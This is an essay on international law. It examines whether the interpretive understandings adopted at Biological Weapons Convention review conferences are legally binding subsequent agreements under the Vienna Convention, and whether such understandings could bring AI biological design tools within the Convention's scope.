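# The legal force of Biological Weapons Convention review conference understandings, and whether they could cover AI design tools

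## The Convention, its review conferences and the rules for reading treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a treaty under which states give up biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972, entered into force in March 1975, and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review*, counted 183 parties in March 2021. The Convention's fifteen short articles do not create an inspectorate or send disputes about its meaning to a court, so in practice the parties have to settle that meaning among themselves.

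They do so mainly at review conferences, which meet in Geneva about every five years. A successful conference ends with a final declaration, in which the parties state their agreed views on the treaty article by article. Some sentences explain what an article covers or how states should carry it out, and diplomats call these "additional understandings." The parties have added more of them over time, though the wording of the Convention has not changed since 1972.

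Lawyers disagree about the legal force of review conference understandings. On one view, they are agreements on interpretation, which anyone interpreting the treaty must take into account. On another, they are only politically binding, so states expect one another to keep them but break no law by departing from them. For decades the disagreement concerned matters such as synthetic toxins and crop diseases. It now also concerns AI models that design proteins, genomes and other molecules, since a sentence in a final declaration would be the simplest way for the parties to agree that the Convention covers such models. The legal test comes from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, particularly Articles 31 and 32.

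### The articles that matter

Under Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two kinds of items. The first is "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production", unless a prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purpose justifies their types and quantities. Prophylactic purposes include making vaccines, and protective purposes include testing masks and detectors. The second is weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins" in war or for other hostile purposes.

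The condition about types and quantities, known as the general purpose criterion, makes the ban depend on purpose instead of a list of forbidden organisms. For example, doctors inject minute doses of botulinum toxin to treat muscle disorders, and a hospital may stock it for that use, but a state that filled tanks with it could offer no medical reason for the amount. The word "types" extends the ban to any agent that no peaceful programme would need in any amount. Pearson (2001), in *New Scientific and Technological Developments of Relevance to the Fifth Review Conference*, a report on an expert workshop in Prague, observed that the criterion brings in all agents and toxins, "past, present and future", so no schedule has to be amended when biologists make something new. However, an inspector could not tell whether a flask was lawful by looking at it, because the same flask can be lawful in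 one building and unlawful in another.

Under Article III, a party may not transfer any of the items in Article I "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. It also may not "assist, encourage, or induce" any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them. The ban on assistance covers fewer recipients than the ban on transfers, because it names only states and bodies made up of states.

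Article IV requires each party, in accordance with its constitutional processes, to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the activities in Article I on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. This covers activities by private persons, but the Convention puts no duties on companies or laboratories directly. Each government must impose those duties through its own law, and it has some freedom in how it does so.

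Article XI lets any party propose an amendment. Once a majority of the parties have accepted an amendment, it takes effect for those parties only. For any other party, it takes effect on the day that party accepts it. The Convention has 183 parties, so 92 acceptances would bring an amendment into force and could leave 91 states under the old text. No amendment has ever entered into force.

Article XII provides for a conference "to review the operation of the Convention", with a view to ensuring that states are realising its purposes and provisions. The review must take account of "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention", which is why the conferences regularly consider new science. However, Article XII does not expressly empower them to interpret the treaty, and it does not mention a declaration.

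### Review conferences and their declarations

Article XII provides for only one review conference, five years after entry into force. That conference met in March 1980 and decided that there should be another, according to *Background information document submitted by the Implementation Support Unit* (2018). (The Unit is a small United Nations office in Geneva that has served the parties since the Sixth Review Conference created it in 2006.) Later conferences made it a rule to meet every five years, so regular review rests more on the parties' decisions than on the treaty's text.

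The United Nations' *Final Document* (2006), from the Sixth Review Conference, illustrates how a review conference produces a declaration. A Committee of the Whole, in which every delegation may speak, spent eleven meetings going through the Convention article by article. The president then held informal consultations, in which one ambassador handled Articles I to IV and XII and others handled the rest. The drafting committee held no formal meetings. On the last day, the conference adopted the result by consensus, that is, without a vote or formal objection.

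A final document of this kind has three parts: a report on how the conference ran, the final declaration, and a set of decisions and recommendations for the years ahead. The final declaration opens with a Solemn Declaration of general aims and then goes through the articles in turn. Revill and colleagues traced the separate part on decisions to 2002, when the resumed Fifth Review Conference could not agree on an article-by-article text and needed something else to adopt. That part matters because, for instance, the Support Unit would cease to exist without a decision to renew its mandate.

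The sentences of a declaration vary widely in what they commit anyone to. The 2006 conference "declares" that the Convention is comprehensive in its scope and "reaffirms" that the use of biological agents for other than peaceful purposes is effectively a violation of Article I. It "calls upon" parties to pass penal laws and "encourages" them to name a national contact point. It merely "takes note" of a suggestion that states might discuss how to deliver emergency assistance. The legal force of a declaration may therefore differ from one sentence to the next.

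In a background paper for the Eighth Review Conference, which Revill and colleagues quote, the Support Unit defined an additional understanding or agreement as one that "interprets, defines or elaborates the meaning or scope of a provision" or "provides instructions, guidelines or recommendations on how a provision should be implemented".

Some understandings interpret the Convention. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Third Review Conference* (1992), the parties noted in 1991 that experiments releasing pathogens or toxins into the open air with no peaceful justification are inconsistent with Article I. They also affirmed that Article III is comprehensive enough to cover any recipient "at international national or subnational levels", which includes terrorist groups as well as governments. Other understandings concern implementation. In the 2006 declaration, for example,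 the parties called for laws that apply to a state's own nationals abroad, if its constitution permits.

Recommendations and binding interpretations are not always easy to tell apart. In 2006 the parties called for "effective national export controls" under Article III. This could be read as a recommendation about what would be useful, or as a view of what Article III already requires, since a state without export controls has little means of keeping its promise not to transfer. The Support Unit's definition classifies sentences by their function, not their legal status, so both a recommendation and a binding interpretation can count as additional understandings.

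Pearson gave a practical reason for making such statements even though the general purpose criterion already covers everything. In his account, the conferences change none of the prohibitions, but their reaffirmations keep anyone from supposing that some new technique falls outside Article I. Nicholas Sims, a historian of the Convention whom Revill and colleagues cite, described a more ambitious process, in which each conference builds on the understandings of the last and puts "flesh on the bare bones of the Convention text". Pearson's account treats the statements as clarifying what is already in the Convention, while Sims's suggests that they add to it, and this difference recurs throughout the legal debate.

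### What the parties have agreed about scope

The understandings that matter most for new technology concern the scope of Article I. The table shows what each conference contributed. The 1991 and 2006 wording comes from the final documents just described, the 1996 wording from the United Nations' *Final Document* (1996), and the 2011 wording from the United Nations' *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011). Pearson reprints the 1980 and 1986 passages. For 2016, the source is a written statement in which Duncan (2017), then a British Foreign Office minister, reported the outcome to Parliament.

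| Review conference | Contribution on the scope of Article I |
|---|---|
| First, 1980 | Article I has proved "sufficiently comprehensive" to cover recent scientific and technological developments |
| Second, 1986 | The Convention applies to natural and "artificially created" agents and toxins, and to "synthetically produced analogues" of toxins. Article I applies to "all such developments", with microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology as examples |
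| Third, 1991 | The ban includes agents and toxins "harmful to plants and animals, as well as humans", and agents that someone has altered as well as created |
| Fourth, 1996 | The "components" of agents and toxins come in. Molecular biology and applications of genome studies join the list of examples |
| Fifth, 2001–2002 | No article-by-article declaration |
| Sixth, 2006 | Article I applies to all scientific and technological developments "in the life sciences" and also "in other fields of science relevant to the Convention" |
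| Seventh, 2011 | The same sentence, with a note that science and technology will be a standing item at the meetings of 2012–2015 |
| Eighth, 2016 | Renewed agreement that Article I applies to all scientific and technological developments |
| Ninth, 2022 | No article-by-article declaration |

Genetic engineering entered the declarations in 1986, ten years before the reference to genome studies. The 1996 conference added a statement on the use of biological weapons, which Article I does not expressly forbid.

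The parties have said since the First Review Conference in 1980 that Article I keeps pace with science, but they have changed the wording. In 1980 they spoke only about the past, saying that the article had "proved" wide enough to cover recent work. From 1986 to 1996 they began with their "apprehensions" about particular fields and then reaffirmed that the undertaking in Article I applies to all such developments. In 2006 they first stated the point in general form, without apprehensions or a list of fields. They introduced this sentence with "reaffirms", which presents it as what Article I had always meant, although no earlier declaration puts it in those terms.

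The lists before 2006 were open-ended, since they began with "inter alia" (among other things), and Pearson thought their broad terms were deliberate. But every example on them was a branch of biology. The 2006 wording refers to "other fields of science relevant to the Convention", which makes clear that a development need not come from a biology laboratory. However, agreeing that Article I applies to a development does not mean agreeing that it forbids the development. Genetic engineering, for example, has been on the list since 1986 and is lawful everywhere for peaceful purposes. The 2006 sentence also does not address whether the words "agents", "toxins" and "equipment" can describe software at all.

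The sentence also does not record a finding about any technology. Article XII requires the parties to take new science into account, but Revill and colleagues, several of whom had worked at the conferences as diplomats or officials, judged that the parties had never reviewed it systematically and in depth. Before the 1996 conference, for example, seven states sent background papers. Britain's paper was eleven pages long and the American one eight. Cuba described the work of its own laboratories in three pages, and Finland sent a single line stating that it had made no relevant developments.

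Specialists tried to do better for the next conference. The Prague workshop of 2001 brought together 49 people from 19 countries, more than half of them from government departments or agencies that would take part in the Fifth Review Conference or advise the delegations. The organisers asked each main speaker whether the 1996 wording still covered developments in the speaker's field and, if not, which words to add. One session dealt with genomics and information technology and included a talk on bioinformatics, the use of computers to analyse biological data. The Fifth Review Conference then broke down and produced no declaration.

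Anyone who relies on these texts has to read the original declarations. Later declarations do not repeat everything in earlier ones. For example, the 1986 sentence on synthetic analogues of toxins does not recur under Article I in 1991, 1996, 2006 or 2011. The Support Unit therefore compiles the understandings by article. VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification and implementation, cautions in its *Background documents* that the compilation is only a guide and that the official documents are authoritative.

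Reprints and summaries of the conference texts differ in small ways. Pearson's reprint of the 1991 text has "all microbial agents or toxins", which is narrower than the official version's "all microbial or other biological agents or toxins". In its 2018 history, the BWC Implementation Support Unit summarised the 1986 conference as finding that the Convention covers all relevant "current and future" developments, but the 1986 passages that Pearson reprints do not include the word "future". The summary is a fair inference from those passages, but a state that wanted to dispute it could point to the missing word.

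### The Ninth Review Conference

The most recent conference met from 28 November to 16 December 2022 and did not adopt an article-by-article review. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022), the Committee of the Whole held eleven meetings and reviewed the provisions one by one, but could not reach consensus on a compilation of the proposals. On the final day the president put forward a draft Final Declaration, which also failed to gain consensus. The conference then adopted a final document with two parts instead of three, containing the procedural report and the decisions but no declaration.

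Richard Guthrie, who has written daily reports on BWC meetings since 2006, described that last day in CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). Shortly before noon, the president asked whether delegations could agree to the part of the draft that contained the Solemn Declaration and the review of the articles. After many minutes of silence, Russia indicated that it could not. The president suspended the session, consulted further, and announced in the afternoon that the new draft would omit that entire part. The conference adopted the rest at 18:14.

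In a companion report, CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), Guthrie pointed to disagreement over Articles V and VI, which provide for consultation between parties and for complaints to the Security Council. Russia had made allegations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and Guthrie found it hard to see what common statement on Article VI could have followed. The quarrel therefore does not seem to have been about science. If so, the failure to agree in 2022 is poor evidence that any state had changed its mind about the scope of Article I. Guthrie also thought the loss of the Solemn Declaration was perhaps more serious than the loss of the article-by-article text, because delegations had at least discussed the articles. That may be right politically, but the loss of the article-by-article text matters more for treaty interpretation,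 because that text is where understandings are recorded, and a discussion without an agreed result adds none.

The latest final declaration is therefore the one the parties adopted in November 2016, published in the United Nations' *Final document of the 8th Review Conference* (2017). They have not withdrawn it or any of its predecessors. The preparatory committee for the 2022 conference asked the Support Unit for a new compilation of the additional understandings. The 2022 conference told its new working group on strengthening the Convention to take into account, as appropriate, all documents that the parties had agreed. It also decided to work towards a mechanism for reviewing science and technology, and left its design to the working group, which operates by consensus. The Tenth Review Conference is due no later than 2027, and its tasks include reviewing new scientific and technological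 developments.

### AI design tools

The 2016 declaration came two years before AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, first won the field's main prediction contest. AI design tools, meaning models that propose or evaluate biological sequences, structures or molecules, have since gone well beyond prediction. A researcher can specify a property, such as binding to a given target, and a model will generate candidate proteins to test in the laboratory. Other models estimate how a mutation will affect a protein's function, or suggest small molecules as possible drugs. Models trained on DNA can generate much longer sequences. In September 2025 a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using one to generate complete, working genomes for a virus that infects only bacteria. These tools are ordinarily used in medicine, industry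 and basic research. Unlike them, general language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained mostly on text and serve many purposes, though they can also explain biology, write analysis code and operate the specialised tools for a user. All these models produce information, such as a sequence, a structure, a score or advice, and someone still has to turn it into material in a laboratory.

### Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention

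The Vienna Convention sets rules for how states make, change and end treaties. Its rules on interpretation start from the text. Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning "in their context and in the light of its object and purpose". The interpreter considers these elements together, and none ranks above the others. "Context" is a technical term that includes the rest of the treaty, with its preamble and any annexes, and certain agreements and instruments that accompanied the treaty's conclusion.

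Article 31(3) also requires the interpreter to take into account, together with the context, three things from outside the text. The first is any subsequent agreement between the parties on how to interpret the treaty or apply its provisions. The second is subsequent practice, which is conduct in applying the treaty that establishes the parties' agreement on what it means. The third is any relevant rule of international law that applies between the parties, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans bacteriological methods of warfare. Under Article 31(4), a word can also have a special meaning if the parties intended it to.

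Article 32 covers other aids to interpretation, called supplementary means, such as the negotiating records and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty. An interpreter may use them to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but may use them to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Supplementary means also include supplementary practice, which is conduct in applying a treaty that does not show the agreement of all the parties.

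Interpreters must consider material under Article 31(3), which "shall be taken into account", whereas they "may" have recourse to material under Article 32. The difference could matter for whether BWC Article I covers agents built in a laboratory as well as those found in nature. It probably does, given the ordinary meaning of "biological agents" and the preamble's purpose of completely excluding the possibility that anyone will use such agents as weapons. But the ban covers "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production", and grammatically the words about origin might apply only to toxins, which would leave room to argue that laboratory-built agents are in a different position. The 1986 declaration directly contradicts that argument by stating that the Convention applies to both natural and artificially created agents. An interpreter must take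 that statement into account if it is a subsequent agreement, but if it falls under Article 32, a state that dislikes it can say that the text is clear enough without it.

These rules appear not to apply to the BWC. Under Article 4, the Vienna Convention applies only to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them. It entered into force on 27 January 1980, and the BWC dates from 1972. Several important parties to the BWC, including France, India and Iran, never joined the Vienna Convention. The United States, one of the BWC's three depositary governments, signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but has not ratified it.

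The Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation still apply to the BWC because they are also customary international law. Custom consists of general practice that states accept as law, and it binds them whether or not they have signed a text. Article 4 preserves any rule that would apply to a treaty independently of the Vienna Convention. The International Court of Justice has repeatedly held that Article 31 reflects custom, and it has applied the article to treaties far older than the BWC. In *Kasikili/Sedudu Island* (1999), it used Article 31 to interpret an Anglo-German treaty of 1890 in a dispute between Botswana and Namibia, neither of which was a party to the Vienna Convention. In 2002, in a case between Indonesia and Malaysia over the islands of Ligitan and Sipadan, it treated both Article 31 and Article 32 as custom and applied them to a treaty of 1891, although Indonesia was not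 a party to the Vienna Convention.

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafted the Vienna rules, took the same position in 2018, when it completed thirteen conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice. Conclusion 2 confirms that Articles 31 and 32 also apply as customary law. Conclusion 11 concerns decisions that parties to a treaty adopt at their conferences.

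## When a conference declaration counts as a subsequent agreement

Under Conclusion 11, it makes no difference whether a conference calls its text a decision, a resolution or a declaration. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018), a conference decision embodies a subsequent agreement "in so far as it expresses agreement in substance between the parties" on how to interpret the treaty. The words "in so far as" allow one sentence of a declaration to qualify while the next one fails. Conclusion 4 defines a subsequent agreement, closely following Article 31(3)(a), and the definition contains four conditions:

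- The parties perform a deliberate common act.
- They do so after concluding the treaty.
- The act expresses agreement between all of them.
- The agreement concerns what the treaty means or how to apply it.

### The four conditions

A subsequent agreement requires a common act by the parties, not just matching positions. The act can be informal, and an exchange of letters is enough. In *C.C.F.T. v. United States* (2008), a dispute under the North American Free Trade Agreement, the United States argued that separate actions by the three member governments amounted to a subsequent agreement. The tribunal found too little evidence of one, although it accepted the same evidence as proof of subsequent practice. The International Law Commission takes a similar view of agreements within smaller groups. If each regional group of BWC parties issued its own matching statement on toxins, the parties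 would still not have made a subsequent agreement. A final declaration is a clearer case because a conference open to all the parties adopts it as a single text on one day.

The timing condition is easy to meet. States have "concluded" a treaty in this sense once its text is final, even if it enters into force years later. Negotiators finished the BWC's text in 1971, and the parties adopted their first final declaration in 1980.

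"The parties" in Article 31(3)(a) means all the parties. If all but a few of the BWC's parties agreed on a reading of Article I, an interpreter could, but need not, use their agreement under Article 32. Review conferences adopt their declarations by consensus, which does not by itself prove that every party agreed on the substance.

The last condition is that the agreement must be one "regarding" the treaty's interpretation or application. The International Law Commission says this requires the parties to intend to clarify what the treaty means or how it applies, though they may have other aims too. Two cases show how an agreed text can fail this condition. In *Jan Mayen* (1993), a maritime boundary dispute between Denmark and Norway, the International Court of Justice declined to use a later treaty between them to interpret an earlier one because the later treaty did not refer to the earlier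 one. In *Ng Ka Ling* (1999), Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal considered an immigration booklet that recorded the "common view" of British and Chinese officials. The officials belonged to a group that the two countries had set up under their Joint Declaration on Hong Kong. The court nevertheless held that the booklet's purpose was not to interpret or apply the Joint Declaration.

BWC declarations go through the Convention article by article and place each sentence under the article it concerns, so they avoid the problem in *Jan Mayen*. They do not always avoid the one in *Ng Ka Ling*, because a sentence under the heading "Article IV" can still only report what some parties have done or recommend what others might do.

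A subsequent agreement lasts until the parties replace it. The Commission says that one party's later disagreement will not normally end the agreement, because good faith prevents a state from simply disavowing expectations that a common interpretation has created. Russia's refusal to accept the draft declaration in 2022 therefore left any earlier agreements in place.

### Why the agreement need not be binding

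Under Conclusion 10, an agreement under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention "may, but need not, be legally binding". The parties must share an understanding of what the treaty means, know that they share it, and accept it. Lawyers often use "agreement" to mean a binding instrument, as the Convention itself does in other articles. If the word had that meaning in Article 31(3), review conference declarations would almost certainly not qualify, because nobody signs or ratifies them.

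The International Law Commission gives two main reasons why a subsequent agreement need not be legally binding. The first is that Article 31(3) only requires an interpreter to take the agreement into account, which is possible even if the agreement creates no duties. The second is that the Commission's 1966 draft of the neighbouring rule on subsequent practice referred to the "understanding" of the parties, and the diplomats who finalised the Vienna Convention treated the change to "agreement" as a matter of drafting. This history directly supports only the rule on practice, but the Commission extends it to subsequent agreements because it takes "agreement" to mean the same in both rules. That seems reasonable, since the two rules stand side by side and serve the same purpose.

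In 1992 a tribunal arbitrating between the United States and Britain over charges at Heathrow Airport described a memorandum of understanding between the two governments as "a potentially important aid to interpretation", but not as a source of independent legal rights and duties. The memorandum helped the tribunal to work out what rights the airlines had under the treaty.

Most states that commented on Conclusion 10 accepted this point. Georg Nolte, the German lawyer who led the Commission's work on the subject, collected the responses. His *Fifth report on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) describes France's worry that if the agreement did not have to be binding, the rule might cover "purely political acts or decisions". Nolte replied that the rule covers only a common understanding of what the treaty means, and that such an understanding "cannot be a purely political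 act".

This reply holds as a matter of definition, but an interpreter cannot use it to recognise a political act. To address France's concern, the interpreter therefore has to ask of each text whether the parties stated a shared view of the treaty or a shared hope.

The International Law Commission's *Comments and observations received from Governments* (2018) records other governments' views. Austria was more supportive than most, writing that informal and non-binding arrangements may amount to subsequent agreements. The Netherlands doubted that it helped to stress what the agreement need not be, and preferred to focus on its legal consequences. The United States criticised other parts of the draft and proposed its own wording for Conclusion 10, but kept the statement that the agreement "need not be legally binding".

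### The BWC as the Commission's example

The International Law Commission uses the BWC as its first example of conference decisions that can be subsequent agreements. In paragraph 11 of its commentary to Conclusion 11, it writes that the review conference has "regularly adopted" understandings on the interpretation of the Convention. The parties use these understandings, it says, to define or elaborate the meaning of the provisions and to adopt guidelines for carrying them out. Paragraphs 17 and 18 give the example of Article I(1), which bans "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins" but does not state what the agents must harm. In 1991 the parties specified that the ban relates to agents and toxins "harmful to plants and animals, as well as humans".

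The Commission likely chose this sentence because it is a definite statement about a named article and rules out a possible argument. Without it, a government could have argued that a weapon is something used against people, so the Convention did not cover a fungus bred to destroy an enemy's wheat. The example is uncontroversial, however, because the ordinary meaning of "biological agents" already includes plant diseases. It therefore does not show what would happen if a declaration gave the text a meaning that some parties found surprising.

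The evidence for the Commission's general statement in paragraph 11 is weaker. The Commission cites the Support Unit's definition of an additional understanding and an article by Piers Millett, who worked in the Unit. Both sources are informed, but they show how the secretariat describes the declarations, not what the governments intended when they adopted them. The Support Unit's definition also includes recommendations on implementation, so a text can be an additional understanding without being a subsequent agreement.

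The Commission gives several warnings in paragraphs 23 to 27. An interpreter must "always" carefully identify the character of a conference decision by looking at how specific and clear its terms are, the text as a whole, its object and purpose, and how the parties have applied it. The parties often do not intend a decision to have any particular legal significance. Many decisions only offer practical options for carrying out a treaty, and these need not express any agreement on interpretation, even if the parties adopt them by consensus. If states later act inconsistently with a decision, that may indicate that they never regarded it as a subsequent agreement.

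The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control shows why such warnings are necessary. The organisation's Legal Counsel advised that decisions of the treaty's conference "undoubtedly represent" a subsequent agreement, because the conference is the supreme body and includes all the parties. The International Law Commission quotes this advice in support of its position, but the advice is too broad. The Counsel inferred the status of every decision from the conference's membership, which shows at most that the right states took part, not that they were interpreting the treaty.

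In 2010 the same conference adopted guidelines on regulating the contents of tobacco products. They listed ways to pay for regulation, such as tobacco taxes, licensing fees and registration fees, and called these "some options that Parties could consider using". The list does not require any party to use these options, and it does not define any term in the treaty. But according to the Commission, by suggesting the options, the parties implicitly agreed that using them is compatible with the treaty. Even a recommendation that imposes no obligation can therefore help to show what a treaty permits.

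### How often conferences interpret treaties

The United States thought the International Law Commission was still making subsequent agreements look too common. In its published comments, it accepted that a conference decision could be a subsequent agreement if it "clearly reflects the agreement of all the treaty's parties (and not just those present)", but called such results "by far the rare exception, not the rule". It wanted Conclusion 11 to say that conference decisions have this effect only in "certain, limited circumstances" and usually do not. It also objected that the commentary gave examples of consensus decisions before explaining that consensus might not be enough, and said the Commission should either delete those examples or explain how they were consistent with that point.

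Nolte recommended no change. The draft already said that conference decisions often provide a range of practical options, and he did not think such conclusions should predict how often they would apply. The Commission kept both the phrase "depending on the circumstances" and the BWC example.

The American comments on Conclusion 11 do not mention the BWC, and they are compatible with treating some BWC understandings as subsequent agreements. Most treaty conference decisions concern budgets, meeting dates, reports and working groups. Decisions that interpret a treaty could therefore be rare overall but still common in a particular kind of document, and an article-by-article declaration is a likely place to find them. However, the comments show that the United States would ask anyone relying on a declaration for clear evidence that all the parties agreed on the particular point.

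### The claim that declarations are only politically binding

Nicholas Sims has described the review conferences largely in political terms. In *New Hope after the Sixth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2007), he wrote that the Convention was developing "politically and endogenously" (from within its existing text), through "politically binding commitments and extended understandings" rather than by amendment or a legally binding protocol. If the parties shared this view, they probably meant their declarations to have no legal effect.

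The history of the Convention strengthens this argument. From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated over a separate protocol that would have legally bound the states that accepted it. They evidently knew how to draft a binding instrument and thought they needed one, which suggests that they saw their declarations as less than binding. The Commission's test also seems to leave room for the objection. Paragraph 38 of the commentary to Conclusion 11 says that a non-binding resolution can be a subsequent agreement if there are "sufficient indications" that the parties intended this, or if their later practice establishes agreement.

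The International Law Commission says in paragraph 26 that a conference's lack of treaty power to take binding decisions does not mean that its decisions are "necessarily legally irrelevant" or "only political commitments". It also quotes Burrus Carnahan, who wrote in a 1987 article on treaty review conferences that their declarations are not binding in themselves but may matter legally, "especially as a source of authoritative interpretations of the treaty".

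This answers the argument that BWC conferences lack the power to bind, but not the argument about intention, since states might have the power to interpret a treaty and choose not to use it. Under Conclusion 4, the parties must intend to clarify the treaty, but they need not intend to create a new obligation, and the Commission notes that courts and tribunals have not required such an intention. When the parties declare that Article I covers plant diseases, they are stating what an existing legal duty includes. It is hard to see how they could adopt such a sentence without intending to say what the article means.

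"Politically binding" better describes promises to do something new. In 1986, for example, the parties agreed to exchange information each year on matters such as high-containment laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. The Convention's text does not require these reports, known as confidence-building measures, and a state that fails to submit one breaks a political commitment. By contrast, a state that breeds a crop disease for use in war breaches Article I itself, and the 1991 declaration is evidence of what that article covers.

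Sims's terms partly reflect this difference. *The Functions of the BTWC Review Conferences* (Sims 2001), based on a talk at the British Foreign Office, describes one function of the conferences as "registering consensus on definitions and extended understandings" of the Convention's language, particularly in Article I. Sims listed politically binding commitments, common positions and agreed procedures among the things that build up from one declaration to the next. But he did not draw a firm legal distinction between these categories. In 2007 he wrote that the confidence-building measures "too" were politically binding, which implies that he thought the same of at least some of what the conferences had agreed before them.

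The attempt to negotiate a protocol is consistent with this reply. The parties were discussing verification, which would have required new duties and procedures that no interpretation of the existing text could supply. Their choice of a protocol suggests that they did not think a declaration could create such duties, but it is little evidence of whether a declaration could clarify the duties they already had.

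The objection therefore does not apply to every sentence in a declaration, but it can apply to some. A state might show, for example, that delegations described a sentence as a political compromise when they adopted it, or that they chose vague words because they could not agree on what the article meant. The more a sentence reads like a promise or an aspiration, the more likely the parties intended only a political commitment.

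### What courts have said about other conferences

No international court appears to have ruled on the status of a BWC declaration. Courts have considered similar texts under trade and climate treaties. The closest comparison is probably *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012), a decision of the World Trade Organization's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body.

As ASIL's *The WTO Appellate Body Outlaws Discrimination in U.S. Flavored Cigarette Ban* explains, Indonesia challenged an American law that banned clove and other flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol. Part of the case concerned timing, because the law took effect after three months and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires a "reasonable interval" between a rule's publication and its entry into force. At a 2001 conference in Doha, trade ministers had adopted a decision that this phrase "shall be understood to mean" normally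 at least six months (paragraph 5.2).

Indonesia argued that paragraph 5.2 was a binding interpretation under a special procedure in the WTO's founding agreement. The Appellate Body disagreed, because the ministers had acted without the required recommendation from the council that oversees trade in goods. But it ruled against the United States in finding that the paragraph was a subsequent agreement (Congressional Research Service, 2012).

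Under the test in paragraph 262 of the WTO Appellate Body's report, the members must have adopted the decision after the treaty, and its terms and content must express an agreement on how to interpret or apply a provision. The Appellate Body found that the words "shall be understood to mean" could not be "merely hortatory" (para. 267) and concluded that paragraph 5.2 met the test (para. 268). The ruling supports the reply to the "politically binding" objection, because the ministers' text counted under Article 31(3)(a) even though it failed as a binding interpretation. However, the ministers' wording was unusually precise. It quoted a phrase from the treaty and defined it in months, and few sentences in BWC declarations are as exact.

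In a later case, *Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging* (2018), a WTO panel considered the Doha Declaration on public health, which concerns the WTO's intellectual property agreement, TRIPS. In paragraph 7.2410, reproduced by Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, the panel noted that the text was a "declaration" and not a "decision", but gave more weight to its adoption by members by consensus, at the highest level, after the treaty. It found that the terms expressed an agreement on "the approach to be followed in interpreting" TRIPS. This suggests that parties can agree on a general approach to a treaty without defining a particular word, which is closer to what BWC conferences do. The panel's finding is weaker authority than *Clove Cigarettes*, though, because on appeal in 2020 the Appellate Body found no need to settle the declaration's legal status.

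According to the Argentine law firm Beccar Varela (2026), the International Court of Justice said in its unanimous advisory opinion on climate change of July 2025 that decisions of climate conferences may create binding obligations. It also said that they may be subsequent agreements under Article 31(3)(a) if they express the parties' agreement on how to interpret the treaty. This is essentially the test in Conclusion 11. The firm's summary refers to "substantial agreement", which could mean that most of the parties agree. The Commission's phrase is "agreement in substance", which means that they all agree on the content, though the United States warned the Commission in 2018 that the phrase might suggest something less than full agreement.

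The Court then applied the test to the Paris Agreement, whose parties aim to hold global warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In paragraph 224 it treated 1.5°C as their agreed primary goal. According to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the Court relied on a scientifically based consensus and on subsequent agreements between the parties. These agreements were decisions of the Paris Agreement's governing conference. In one of them, from Glasgow in 2021, the parties resolved to pursue further efforts towards 1.5°C, but they did not present the decision as a definition of anything in the treaty. The Court thus found an agreed interpretation in much looser language than the ministers had used at Doha.

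The WTO and climate treaties give their conferences wider powers than the BWC does. The climate conference, for instance, is the "supreme body" of the 1992 framework convention on climate change and has a long list of tasks, while BWC Article XII provides only for a review. A state could argue that these rulings do not apply to BWC review conferences, since Conclusion 11 makes the effect of a decision depend primarily on the treaty and the conference's rules. But the difference in powers matters most for decisions presented as binding on the parties. According to the International Law Commission, a subsequent agreement has its authority because it expresses the parties' own understanding, which they can reach wherever they meet. BWC Article XII does not prevent them from doing so at a review conference.

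### Which BWC understandings interpret the Convention

These tests give mixed results when applied to real understandings. The table sorts five understandings from the 1991 and 2006 final documents by what the parties were doing. Sims confirms that in 1996 the parties repeated the statement on open-air releases.

| Understanding | What it does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article I covers agents and toxins harmful to plants and animals, as well as humans (1991) | Interprets | It settles a point that the text leaves open |
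| Open-air experiments with pathogens or toxins are inconsistent with Article I if they have no peaceful justification (1991, 1996) | Interprets | It applies the article to a particular activity |
| Article III covers recipients at international, national or subnational level (1991) | Interprets | It explains how far "any recipient whatsoever" extends |
| Parties should have effective national export controls (2006) | Unclear | It may describe what Article III requires, or only recommend a way to comply |
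| Parties should name a national contact point (2006) | Exhorts | It suggests a useful step and does not explain any duty |

The opening verb does not always show whether a sentence interprets the Convention. In 1991 the parties stated a legal conclusion when they "noted" that unjustified open-air experiments were inconsistent with Article I, even though "noted" sounds weaker than "declares" or "affirms". Article I does not mention experiments or releases, and the parties were saying that at least some of them breach it. By contrast, when the parties "took note" in 2006 of a suggestion about emergency assistance, they acknowledged that someone had made it but did not say what any article meant.

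An understanding can also interpret an article but leave important questions open. Sims pointed out that the statement on open-air experiments is conditional. It rules out only experiments with no peaceful justification. A government that releases a harmless bacterium to test its detectors can claim a protective purpose, and the statement contains no guidance on how to judge that claim.

The call for export controls is the hardest of the five to classify. Article 31(3)(a) covers agreements on what a treaty means and on how to apply it, so a statement that parties must have export controls to comply with Article III would qualify. But the parties "called for" such controls, which is the wording of a request, and they left each government to decide what "effective" meant. A state with no controls could therefore reasonably say that the other parties had urged it to adopt some without agreeing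 that Article III already required them.

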